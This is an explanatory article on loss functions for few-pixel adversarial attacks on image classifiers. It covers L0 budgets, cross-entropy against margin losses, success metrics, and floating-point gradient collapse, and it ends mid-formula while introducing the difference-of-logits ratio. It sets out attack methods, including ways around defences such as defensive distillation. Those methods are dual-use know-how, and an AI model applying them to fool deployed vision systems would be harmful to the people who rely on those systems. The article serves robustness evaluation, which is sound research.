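# Loss functions for few-pixel adversarial attacks on image classifiers

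## Few-pixel attacks and how they are measured

A few-pixel adversarial attack changes a small number of pixels in a picture so that an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, gives the wrong label. A person may notice the altered pixels but can still easily name the object. Similar damage occurs outside the laboratory, such as broken pixels on LED screens and stickers on road signs (Zhong and Liu, 2024, *Sparse-PGD*) or dirt on a windshield (Croce and Hein, 2019, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*). Most researchers, though, run these attacks to measure how robust a classifier is. They search for the harmful pixels using a loss function, a number computed from the classifier's output that tracks how close the picture is to getting a wrong label. A badly chosen loss can make the search fail where a better one would have succeeded, which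 makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

### The classifier and the attacker

The classifiers in this literature are neural networks that compute a raw score Z_i, called the logit, for each class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(Z_i) / Σ_j exp(Z_j), which are positive and sum to one. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

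Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The rival class is the wrong class with the highest logit, in this case dog. The margin is the true class's logit minus the rival's, which is 2 here. An attack succeeds if it makes the margin negative.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that stays close to an original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction. A targeted attack aims for a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "ship" for an image of a cat, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes untargeted attacks as weaker than targeted ones, and as a quicker but often less accurate substitute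 for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original. Few-pixel studies mostly report untargeted attacks.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as each colour value in the image changes. A score-based black-box attacker can only submit images and see the resulting logits or probabilities. In a still harder setting, the attacker sees only the final label. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

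### Pixels and features

The L0 distance between two images is the number of entries in which they differ, and a few-pixel attack has to keep that number at or below a budget k. For a colour image one first has to decide what counts as an entry. Each pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue. Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of its three values has changed:

L0(x, x′) = Σ_i max_j 1[x′_ij ≠ x_ij],

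where i runs over pixels, j over the three colour channels, and the bracket equals 1 when the values differ and 0 otherwise. The alternative is to count every colour value, or feature, separately, so that one pixel can use up three units of the budget. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and 3,072 features.

Carlini and Wagner count the pixels an attack changes, and see little meaning in a rule that lets an attacker change one colour plane but not another. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an earlier sparse attack, is measured by the number of features changed, with each colour value of a pixel counted separately, so they used both counts when comparing against it.

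For the same k, a pixel budget allows more changes than a feature budget. Changing k features affects at most k pixels, but changing k pixels can alter up to 3k features. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) ran the same random-search attack under both rules. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, changing 50 pixels raised one standard network's error to 98.2%, while changing 50 features raised it to 92.8%. The gap was far wider on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist perturbations with a small total change, where error was 81.0% with 24 pixels and 38.3% with 24 features. They call the two settings "not directly comparable".

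Papers that say "pixel" may be counting whole pixels or individual colour values (features). *LP-BFGS attack* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes limiting the number of perturbed pixels, but its method selects features. It gives 1,000 "pixels" as 0.51% of a 256 × 256 colour image, which is correct only if the total is 196,608 features. Its budget of 20 is therefore 20 features, which could fall within as few as seven pixels. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) also counts features, giving a total of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, while Zhong and Liu count pixels.

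### Four measures of size

L0 records how many entries changed and nothing about how far. Three other norms fill that gap. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes over all features, L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and L∞ is the single largest change. Take a perturbation of three pixels, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pixel | Change in red | Change in green | Change in blue |
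|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

Its four sizes are:

- L0 = 3 pixels (or 4 features)
- L1 = 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.8
- L2 = √(0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 1.0
- L∞ = 0.8

A perturbation that shifts every feature of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.02 has an L2 norm of 1.11, nearly the same as in the previous example. But its L0 norm is 1,024 pixels, its L1 norm is 61.4, and its L∞ norm is only 0.02. Different norms can therefore rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders.

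A pixel budget limits only L0. If the attacker had turned the three pixels from black to white, L0 would still be 3, but L1 would be 9, L2 would be 3 and L∞ would be 1. Two attacks can therefore stay within the same budget even if one changes the image several times as much as the other, so some studies report the other norms alongside L0.

### Why a pixel budget is hard to search

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The perturbations allowed under an L1, L2 or L∞ limit form a convex set, but those allowed under a pixel budget do not. With k = 1, an attacker may change pixel A or pixel B, but the perturbation halfway between the two changes both pixels by half as much, which exceeds the budget. The standard gradient method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step that improves the loss and then moves to the nearest allowed point. Under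 a pixel budget, that move discards every change outside the k retained pixels, and so loses much of the step's improvement in the loss.

The attacker must also choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them, and must solve these two problems together. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, even before choosing their colours. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of changes that fools a network is NP-hard. No known method solves it efficiently in every case, so practical attacks approximate the solution.

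A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, which are the only kind an L∞ attack with a tight limit makes. A few-pixel attack, however, can change a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a formal bound in which the error in the gradient's prediction for a full pixel change depends on how sharply the network's output curves over that range, and does not shrink as the search goes on.

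These difficulties show up in results. Croce and colleagues compared a version of projected gradient descent adapted to pixel budgets with their own random search, which uses no gradients. On the ImageNet network mentioned above, again with 50 pixels, the gradient attack reached 87.0% error and the random search reached 98.2%. They observe that projected gradient descent has tended to give accurate estimates under L2 and L∞ limits.

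Limiting L1, which is convex and tends to favour sparse solutions, does not guarantee sparsity, so Zhong and Liu reject it as a way around this problem. For example, the three-pixel perturbation in the table has an L1 of 1.8, the same as changing every feature in the image by about 0.0006.

### Any success within the budget, or the smallest change

Attack algorithms pursue one of two goals. A fixed-budget attack looks for any misclassification it can cause by changing at most k pixels, however large each change. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation, under a chosen norm, that causes a misclassification. One common type of minimum-norm attack is the penalty attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a loss. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of over 100 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain that putting more weight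 on the loss produces a more confident misclassification but a larger perturbation, while putting more weight on the size does the reverse.

As a fixed-budget attack, Sparse-RS always changes its full allowance of k pixels and sets each to an extreme colour, so the size of its perturbations is little guide to how many pixels were needed to fool the classifier. A minimum-norm attack finds a separate perturbation size for each image, so a single run gives the success rate at any budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) stresses this advantage over fixed-budget attacks, which have to be run again for each k.

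A minimum-norm attack's success rate means very little without a limit on how many features the attack may change. On one CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues found that their attack, σ-zero, and an older one, EAD, both succeeded on 100% of images when there was no limit. When they counted only successes that changed 24 features or fewer, the rates were 76.5% for σ-zero and 16.3% for EAD. The median perturbation changed 11 features for σ-zero and 90 for EAD. Neither attack's 100% can be meaningfully compared with, for example, a 60% or 70% success rate from a fixed-budget attack.

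Cutting a minimum-norm attack's results off at k is fairer, but the attack is still judged on a goal it was not designed for. The evidence is mixed on how much this disadvantages it. In its own study, which used 1,000 iterations and budgets counted in features, the minimum-norm attack σ-zero matched or beat the fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 configurations. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which used 10,000 iterations and budgets of 20 pixels, σ-zero left 19–37% of test images correctly classified on nine CIFAR-10 networks, while one variant of sparse projected gradient descent, an attack σ-zero had previously beaten, left 6–15%. The two studies differ in budget unit, search length and choice of networks, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

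### Success rate, robust accuracy and confidence

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that end up with a wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two measures have different denominators. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack on those 900 causes it to mislabel 720, the success rate is 80% (720 of 900) and robust accuracy is 18% (180 of 1,000).

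*AttackBench* instead defines the success rate over the whole test set, as the fraction of images whose successful perturbation is no larger than the budget. An image that the classifier already gets wrong needs a perturbation of size zero, so it counts as a success. This would make the rate in the example 82%. The difference between the two rates can be large if the classifier is inaccurate, but is otherwise small.

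Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an attack fails on an image, either no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or the search missed it, and we can't tell which from robust accuracy alone. The bound can be very loose. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse attacks, with 20 pixels allowed, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a robust accuracy of 84.0% under one gradient attack and 61.4% under Sparse-RS. The order reverses on an ImageNet network with 50 pixels allowed, where robust accuracy is 30.5% under the gradient attack and 40.3% under Sparse-RS, so neither attack alone would assess both networks fairly.

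Comparing classifiers at a single perturbation budget can also mislead, because their ranking may change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues therefore recommend plotting robust accuracy against the size of the allowed perturbation. Seventeen defended networks moved at least five places in the ranking when the researchers varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10.

Confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its wrong answer on an adversarial image. In the cat example, if an attack brings the logits to 3 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 1 for ship, the classifier answers "dog" with a confidence of 0.52. If it brings them to 1, 6 and 1, the confidence is 0.99. Each counts as one success. Attacks differ in confidence partly because they stop at different points. Sparse-RS halts at the first wrong label, while an attack that keeps going can raise the confidence further.

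Averages of confidence and size usually cover only the successful images, which can make a weak attack look better than it is. In a test by Carlini and Wagner on handwritten digits, one loss function had a lower mean L2 than another (3.22 against 3.47) but succeeded on only 44% of the images. The other succeeded on all of them, presumably including the hard ones that need larger changes. Size and confidence are best read alongside the success rate, and Zhang and colleagues report all three together.

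### Why an attack needs a loss

None of these outcome measures can guide the search itself, because misclassification is binary. As an attacker alters a pixel, the label stays "cat" until it jumps to "dog". The gradient is zero everywhere except at that jump, so a white-box attacker cannot use it to choose the next pixel. A score-based attacker cannot use the outcome to rank two failed attempts, even if one has cut the margin from 2 to 0.1 and the other has left it unchanged. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the requirement of a wrong label with a function of the network's output that varies with the image and is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded. Every attack that uses gradients or scores optimises some substitute of this general kind, though not all of the substitutes mark success so exactly. The usual choices are cross-entropy, which depends on the probability of the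 true class, and a loss based on the margin between the true class and its rival.

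## Cross-entropy and margin losses compared

Developers usually train classifiers by lowering cross-entropy (CE), and an untargeted attack can change the image to raise it. The margin loss comes from research on attacks. With two classes, the two losses give the same information, but with more classes they can differ in which of two altered images they rank as closer to fooling the classifier.

### Formulas and gradients

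For an image whose true class is y,

CE = −log p_y = −Z_y + log Σ_i exp(Z_i).

CE is 0 when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. The margin loss, which an attack tries to lower, is

margin loss = max(m, −κ), where m = Z_y − max_{j≠y} Z_j.

The constant κ (kappa), which is zero or more, is how far a wrong class must lead the true class before the loss stops changing. For the photograph of a cat with logits 5 (cat), 3 (dog) and 1 (ship), CE is −log 0.867 = 0.14 and the margin loss is 2.

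A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x. By the chain rule,

∇_x L = Σ_i (∂L/∂Z_i) ∇_x Z_i.

The factors ∇_x Z_i describe how each logit responds to each colour value and depend only on the network and the image. The choice of loss affects only the weights ∂L/∂Z_i.

In CE, the term −Z_y contributes −1 to the true class's weight. The derivative of log Σ_i exp(Z_i) with respect to Z_i is exp(Z_i) / Σ_j exp(Z_j), which is p_i. Hence

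∂CE/∂Z_y = −(1 − p_y), and ∂CE/∂Z_j = p_j for every wrong class j.

A step that raises cross-entropy pushes the true logit down with weight 1 − p_y and each wrong logit up with weight p_j. The upward weights also sum to 1 − p_y.

The margin loss has simpler weights. While m is above −κ, they are +1 for the true class, −1 for the rival and 0 for every other class, so a step that lowers the loss pushes the true logit down and the rival's up with equal and constant force. Once m drops below −κ, every weight is zero, so the loss no longer pushes either logit.

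The cat example shows the difference at three points in an attack:

| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Margin m | CE | Push on true logit, CE | Push, margin loss with κ = 0 | Push, margin loss with κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3.2, 1 | −0.2 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 6, 1 | −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy gives the gradient a small weight at the start of the attack, when the classifier still assigns a high probability to the correct class, and the largest weight after the attack has succeeded. If that probability starts at 99.99%, the initial weight is only 0.0001, small enough that rounding errors can begin to matter.

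Rounding errors aside, whether a small gradient harms an attack depends on how the attack uses it. The factor 1 − p_y is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change which pixel has the largest gradient. It also doesn't affect attacks that use only the gradient's sign or rescale the gradient to a fixed length. It can harm a penalty attack, because the gradient of the loss may be too small to outweigh the penalty for changing the image at all.

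The gradients of the two losses can also differ in direction. After dividing out the common factor 1 − p_y, CE splits its upward push among the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. In the first row of the table, dog gets 88% of the push and ship 12%, while the margin loss puts all of it on dog. The two directions are nearly the same when one wrong class holds almost all the remaining probability, and they differ more when many wrong classes share it.

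### The margin of log-probabilities

Some attacks compute the margin from log-probabilities instead of logits. Zhang and colleagues offer their few-pixel attack with three losses, namely CE, the margin of logits and the margin of log-probabilities. The last two are the same function. Softmax gives

log p_i = Z_i − log Σ_j exp(Z_j),

and the second term, the normaliser, has the same value for every class. It cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

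log p_y − max_{j≠y} log p_j = Z_y − max_{j≠y} Z_j = m.

In the cat example, log 0.867 − log 0.117 is 2, the same as 5 − 3. Because the two functions agree at every image, their gradients agree too. If an experiment finds a gap between them, the cause has to be something other than the loss, such as rounding, randomness or a difference in the code. (Zhang and colleagues' printed formulas take the largest value of Z_y − Z_j, which, read literally, compares the true class with the weakest wrong class instead of the strongest. That is probably a slip, and the normaliser cancels either way.)

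Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, put the same identity another way. With its sign reversed, the margin is the sum of the untargeted CE loss, −log p_y, and the log-probability of the rival class, log p_r. Rearranging gives

CE = −m − log p_r.

CE can therefore rise because the margin falls, which is what the attacker needs, or because the rival class becomes less probable, which by itself brings the attack no closer to success.

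The probability margin p_y − p_r equals p_y(1 − e^(−m)), so it has the same sign as m, but its size also depends on the true-class probability p_y.

### From two classes to a thousand

With two classes, p_y = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and so

CE = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Cross-entropy (CE) falls steadily as the margin m rises, so both losses rank any two candidate images the same way, except that the margin loss treats all images with m below −κ as equally good. A search that only compares loss values would make the same choices under either loss until its first success. The two gradients also point the same way, but CE's is scaled down by the factor 1 − p_y.

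With K classes, dividing the softmax formula through by exp(Z_y) gives

CE = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^(−(Z_y − Z_j))).

The sum has K − 1 terms, one for each wrong class. The rival's term is the largest and equals e^(−m), and each of the others lies between 0 and e^(−m). The whole sum is therefore at least e^(−m) and at most (K − 1)e^(−m), which gives

log(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ CE ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)).

Cross-entropy is close to the lower bound when one wrong class has nearly all the probability not assigned to the true class. It reaches the upper bound when all the wrong classes are tied.

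The gap between the bounds limits how far the two losses can disagree:

| Number of classes | Range of CE at m = 0 | Width of that range | Limit on the difference in margin between images with equal CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 only | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 2.30 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 to 6.91 | 6.21 | 6.91 |

The last column comes from solving the bounds for m. At any fixed CE, the possible margins span an interval of length log(K − 1). If two candidates' margins differ by more than log(K − 1), CE and the margin loss rank them the same way.

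The row for m = 0 marks the decision boundary. A CE below log 2, or 0.69, means the true class has a probability above one half, so the classification is correct. A CE above log K, where K is the number of classes, means the true class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class has more and the classification is wrong. Between those two values, CE alone does not determine whether the classification is correct. With ten classes, this range covers true-class probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5, and with 1,000 classes, from 0.001 to 0.5.

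The disagreement could in principle be extreme on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.288 and the other 999 classes have about 0.0007 each. The true class is then some 400 times as probable as any other class, yet CE is 1.25, which is higher than for an image that the classifier misclassifies with probabilities of 0.49 for the true class and 0.51 for a wrong one. But networks rarely spread probability so evenly, and the bounds give only the worst case. The share of the range that a network's images occupy depends on which classes it tends to confuse as well as on the number of classes.

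### Is cross-entropy the wrong objective?

An attack on a ten-class classifier might produce two candidate images that both stay within the pixel budget. For image A, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine about 0.099. For image B, it gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51.

| | True class | Strongest wrong class | CE | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
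| Image A | 0.11 | 0.099 | 2.21 | 0.11 | Correct |
| Image B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | −0.04 | Wrong |

An attack that maximised CE would choose A and fail, although B would have succeeded. The margin loss correctly ranks B above A.

The example is slightly modified from one by Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In their version, the CE of the first image grows roughly as log K while that of the second stays near log 2, so the ranking gets worse as classes are added. They trace the problem to the fact that CE, divided by log 2, is an upper bound on classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Lowering this bound in training forces the error down too, but an attacker can raise the bound while the error stays at zero.

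The margin does not have this defect. Robey and colleagues consider an attacker who finds the perturbation and wrong class j that together maximise Z_j − Z_y. They prove that the attack succeeds if this maximum is positive, and that no allowed perturbation produces a wrong label if it is zero or less. They state this for perturbations of limited norm, but the proof does not depend on the shape of the allowed set, so it also holds for a pixel budget. The result requires the true maximum, which a practical search under a pixel budget is not guaranteed to find.

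They also construct a classifier on which even a perfect search with CE fails. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes with logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the starting point (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the point by an L2 distance of at most 0.8. CE is highest when the attacker moves the full distance along x₂, which gives logits of 0.2, 0 and 0 and a CE of 0.97, but the point is still classified correctly. Increasing both inputs equally gives logits of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the point is misclassified as the third class, although CE is only 0.92. The two wrong logits are opposites, so raising one lowers the other. Maximising the margin does this, while maximising CE leaves them tied at 0.

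These examples prove that CE can mislead an attack, but they don't show how often it does. With K classes, a correctly classified image can't have a CE above log K, so an attack that can push CE past that value will succeed. An attack that stops at the first wrong label, as Sparse-RS by Croce and colleagues does, would also never replace image B with image A after finding B. The misalignment hurts such an attack only if it steers the search away from B before B is found.

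A loss that uses every logit can also help. Suppose changing the available pixels can do little to make a cat look like a dog but could make it look like a ship. The margin loss gives "ship" no weight until it overtakes "dog", while CE gives it some weight from the first step. Xie and colleagues similarly report that CE spreads an attack across several wrong classes at once but doesn't concentrate it well on the best one. Robey and colleagues address the margin loss's narrow focus by running a separate margin attack against each wrong class and keeping the best result, which takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

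Xie and colleagues also provide the broadest comparison, but they used dense attacks, which change every pixel slightly, so their results apply only indirectly to few-pixel attacks. They attacked 29 networks trained to resist such changes and varied only the loss. With standard projected gradient descent, the margin loss left a lower robust accuracy than CE on 26 of the 29. Its average advantage was 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes. On ImageNet, where the bounds allow the two losses to disagree most, the median advantage was only 0.2 points. When they switched to a version that adapts its step size, CE was the stronger loss on six of the 11 ImageNet networks. The number of classes is therefore a poor guide to how much CE weakens an attack. The margin loss's advantage varied far more between individual networks, and was 7.8 points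 on one ImageNet defence.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) likewise puts the usual difference at a few percentage points or less, but describes a defence against which attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with CE and over 32% with the margin loss. The explanation was that the gradient's length varied by several orders of magnitude under CE, but by no more than about one order of magnitude under the margin loss. So even a large gap between the two losses need not come from misalignment.

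If alignment and breadth are both useful, a loss that combines them should do better than a loss with only one. Xie and colleagues tested such a loss, the margin of plain probabilities. It changes sign exactly when the label does, and every logit affects it through the softmax normaliser. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of −log p_y and log p_r, with weights p_y and p_r. Attacks using this loss left lower robust accuracy than attacks using CE or the ordinary margin loss on all 29 networks, though often by only a few tenths of a point.

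### Targeted forms

In a targeted attack with target class t, both losses change their form and the attacker lowers both:

targeted CE = −log p_t

targeted margin loss = max(max_{j≠t} Z_j − Z_t, −κ)

Much as before, the margin loss pushes the target's logit up and the strongest other logit down with constant weight until the target's logit is higher by κ.

In a targeted attack, CE behaves in the opposite way. A step that lowers −log p_t pushes the target's logit up with weight 1 − p_t and every other logit j down with weight p_j. At the start of an attack p_t is usually close to zero, so the push is near full strength. If the target for the cat photograph is "ship", the initial weight is 0.98, compared with 0.13 for the untargeted attack on the same image. The push fades only as the target class wins. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes this saturation in targeted attacks meant to transfer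 between networks, where the target's lead grows quickly under CE and then levels off. CE therefore suits an attacker who wants any success, but not one who wants a large lead.

The misalignment argument is also different for targeted attacks. A targeted attacker who minimizes CE lowers an upper bound on the error of not being classified as t, much as a developer does in training. Once −log p_t is below log 2, the target has more than half the probability, so the attack has succeeded regardless of the number of classes K. An untargeted attack is guaranteed to succeed only when p_y falls below 1/K, which is a stricter requirement as K grows. CE can still misrank two targeted candidates when neither gives the target more than half the probability.

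In Sparse-RS, Croce and colleagues use the margin loss for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones. Their search uses no gradients, so the choice of loss affects only which candidates the search keeps.

### Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives

Much of the margin loss's popularity comes from an experiment by Carlini and Wagner, who tested seven candidate losses in targeted penalty attacks under the L2 norm.

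Each test used 1,000 random instances and three choices of target: the easiest wrong class for each image, a random one and the hardest. They also tried three ways of keeping colour values within the valid range. For every attack they searched for the best constant c in 20 rounds of bisection, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each round. The candidates came out in the same order on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, so they printed only the figures for digits. The table gives the mean L2 size of the successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets, for the method of handling colour values that they went on to use:

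| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2: margin of probabilities, cut off at 0 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3: smooth version of f2 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4: shortfall of p_t below 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5: a logarithm of p_t | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
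| f6: margin of logits, cut off at 0 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7: smooth version of f6 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The best objective, f6, is the targeted margin loss with κ = 0. Carlini and Wagner added κ afterwards to get more confident misclassifications, at the expense of somewhat larger perturbations. They call CE the worst performer in their text and report a factor of three between the best and worst objectives, but CE does better than that in their table, where it succeeded on every image with perturbations 25–29% larger than those of f6. The three objectives built directly on probabilities did much worse, failing on as many as 83% of images, which is why their mean perturbation sizes for the hardest targets look so low.

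Carlini and Wagner explain the ranking through the constant c. A single value of c has to balance perturbation size against loss throughout the search, which works only if the gradient of the loss stays at a similar scale. A loss built on logits meets this condition, because they found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. Probabilities are nearly flat at first, so a loss built on them needs a large constant (about a million on average for f4). When the probabilities later change steeply, that constant is far too large, and the attack overshoots, reducing the loss without keeping the perturbation small.

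This accounts well for f4, whose weight on the target logit is p_t(1 − p_t) and therefore starts close to zero. It is harder to reconcile with CE. They report that the gradient of f1 grows from about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to about 2⁻¹ at the adversarial one, but the weight on the target logit in −log p_t starts near 1 and shrinks. That growth would fit the CE of the true class, and the printed formula for f1, one minus a cross-entropy, has the sign that such a loss would need. However, the attack with f1 reached the target class every time, which a loss that ignored the target is very unlikely to achieve.

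As printed, the formula for f5 takes the logarithm of a negative number. If the intended formula was −log(2p_t), f5 is targeted CE minus a constant and has identical gradients, and its perturbations were only 2–6% larger than those of f6. The experiment is good evidence for using logits rather than raw probabilities in this kind of attack, but much weaker evidence against CE.

Later papers disagree about which loss works better. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reran the Carlini–Wagner attack with the logit margin on two small CIFAR-10 networks and got 100% success on both. It recommends objectives built on logits because a loss computed after softmax can vary exponentially and leave the attack with almost no signal. By contrast, *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that, of the methods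 it studied, cross-entropy produced adversarial examples fastest and with the smallest L2 change, although the logit losses could push the logits beyond a level that cross-entropy could not exceed.

How well a loss performs depends heavily on the algorithm that uses it, and the margin of probabilities has the most uneven record. As f2, it failed on 56% of images with random targets, but it was the strongest loss on every network in Xie and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that their attacks step by the sign of the gradient and have no size penalty, so a tiny gradient does no harm as long as its sign is right.

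The same paper brought the margin loss to few-pixel attacks. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs their L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contribute least, until the remaining set is too small to fool the classifier. Once the classifier predicts the target class, a margin loss with κ = 0 is zero. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the attack then only shrinks the perturbation. The untargeted form max(m, −κ) adapts this targeted loss. Carlini and Wagner left untargeted attacks out of their study, and they compared the seven objectives only under L2, not under a limit on the number of pixels.

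## Vanishing gradients, rounding errors and rescaled losses

In an untargeted attack with CE, the gradient is smallest on the images the classifier is most confident about. In exact arithmetic, it would still point in a useful direction, but on a very confident classifier, rounding errors can distort the computed gradient's direction or reduce it to exactly zero. The attack then stalls, making a network that may be easy to fool look robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

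### Where 32-bit arithmetic fails

Standard software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before computing the softmax, to prevent overflow. On a correctly classified image, the true class then contributes exactly 1 to the denominator, and with two classes the other class adds e^(−m), where m is the margin. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant decimal digits, so adding e^(−m) to 1 gives exactly 1 once e^(−m) falls below 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006), which happens when the margin exceeds 24 log 2, or about 16.6. The computed p_y is then 1, so CE is 0 and the gradient on the true logit, whose size is 1 − p_y, is also 0.

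The pushes on the wrong classes last longer. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, point out that the software computes these from small numbers directly, without first adding them to 1. A 32-bit number can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸, so these pushes survive up to a margin of about 88. With two classes, the results are:

| Margin | Exact size of both pushes | Computed push on true logit | Computed push on rival |
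|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows an absorption error, in which adding a small number to a much larger one leaves the larger one unchanged. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) named this case "Softmax Collapse". The bottom row shows underflow, in which the number is too small to store.

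With more than two classes, the collapse depends on the sum of the wrong classes' exponentials, so it can start at a somewhat larger margin. It starts between 16.6 and 18.8 with ten classes, and between 16.6 and 23.5 with 1,000. At lower precision, it starts at a smaller margin. Barron and colleagues put the threshold at 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. At that margin, a two-class network is only 99.6% confident. In 64-bit arithmetic, the threshold is 36.7.

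After the collapse, the gradient is wrong as well as small. The exact weights on the logits sum to zero, so a change to the image that raises every logit equally does not change CE. The computed gradient includes the contributions of the wrong logits but omits that of the true one, so it wrongly indicates that the same change would increase CE.

### What a sign step can and cannot repair

A gradient that is merely too small doesn't harm an attack that steps by the gradient's sign or rescales the gradient to a fixed length. But the sign of zero is zero, and neither method can restore the true logit's missing contribution to the gradient or remove rounding errors that differ between features. Multiplying the finished gradient by a large constant doesn't help either, so the attacker has to shrink the logits before they enter the softmax.

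Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets. They ran 100 sign steps of projected gradient descent with CE, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the predicted label. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits gave a much lower robust accuracy. Even APGD, their attack with automatic step sizes, left 78.9% robust accuracy when it used CE on the original logits, against a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Their combination of four attacks cut robust accuracy to 40.2%.

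An earlier defence, defensive distillation, failed in a similar way against attacks that change only some of the pixels. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that the defence shrank gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰ and, on one network, raised the share of input features an attacker had to change from 1.55% to 14.08%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the softmax inputs and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of handwritten digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37 of 784.

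However, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that a logit version of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack also failed on distilled networks, for a different reason. Raising a wrong class's logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, so an attack that values all logit changes equally can waste pixels on classes that the network has no chance of predicting. The margin loss avoids this by ignoring every wrong class except the rival.

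### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Their difference-of-logits ratio, which an untargeted attack tries to increase, is

DLR = −m / (Z_(1) − Z_(3)),

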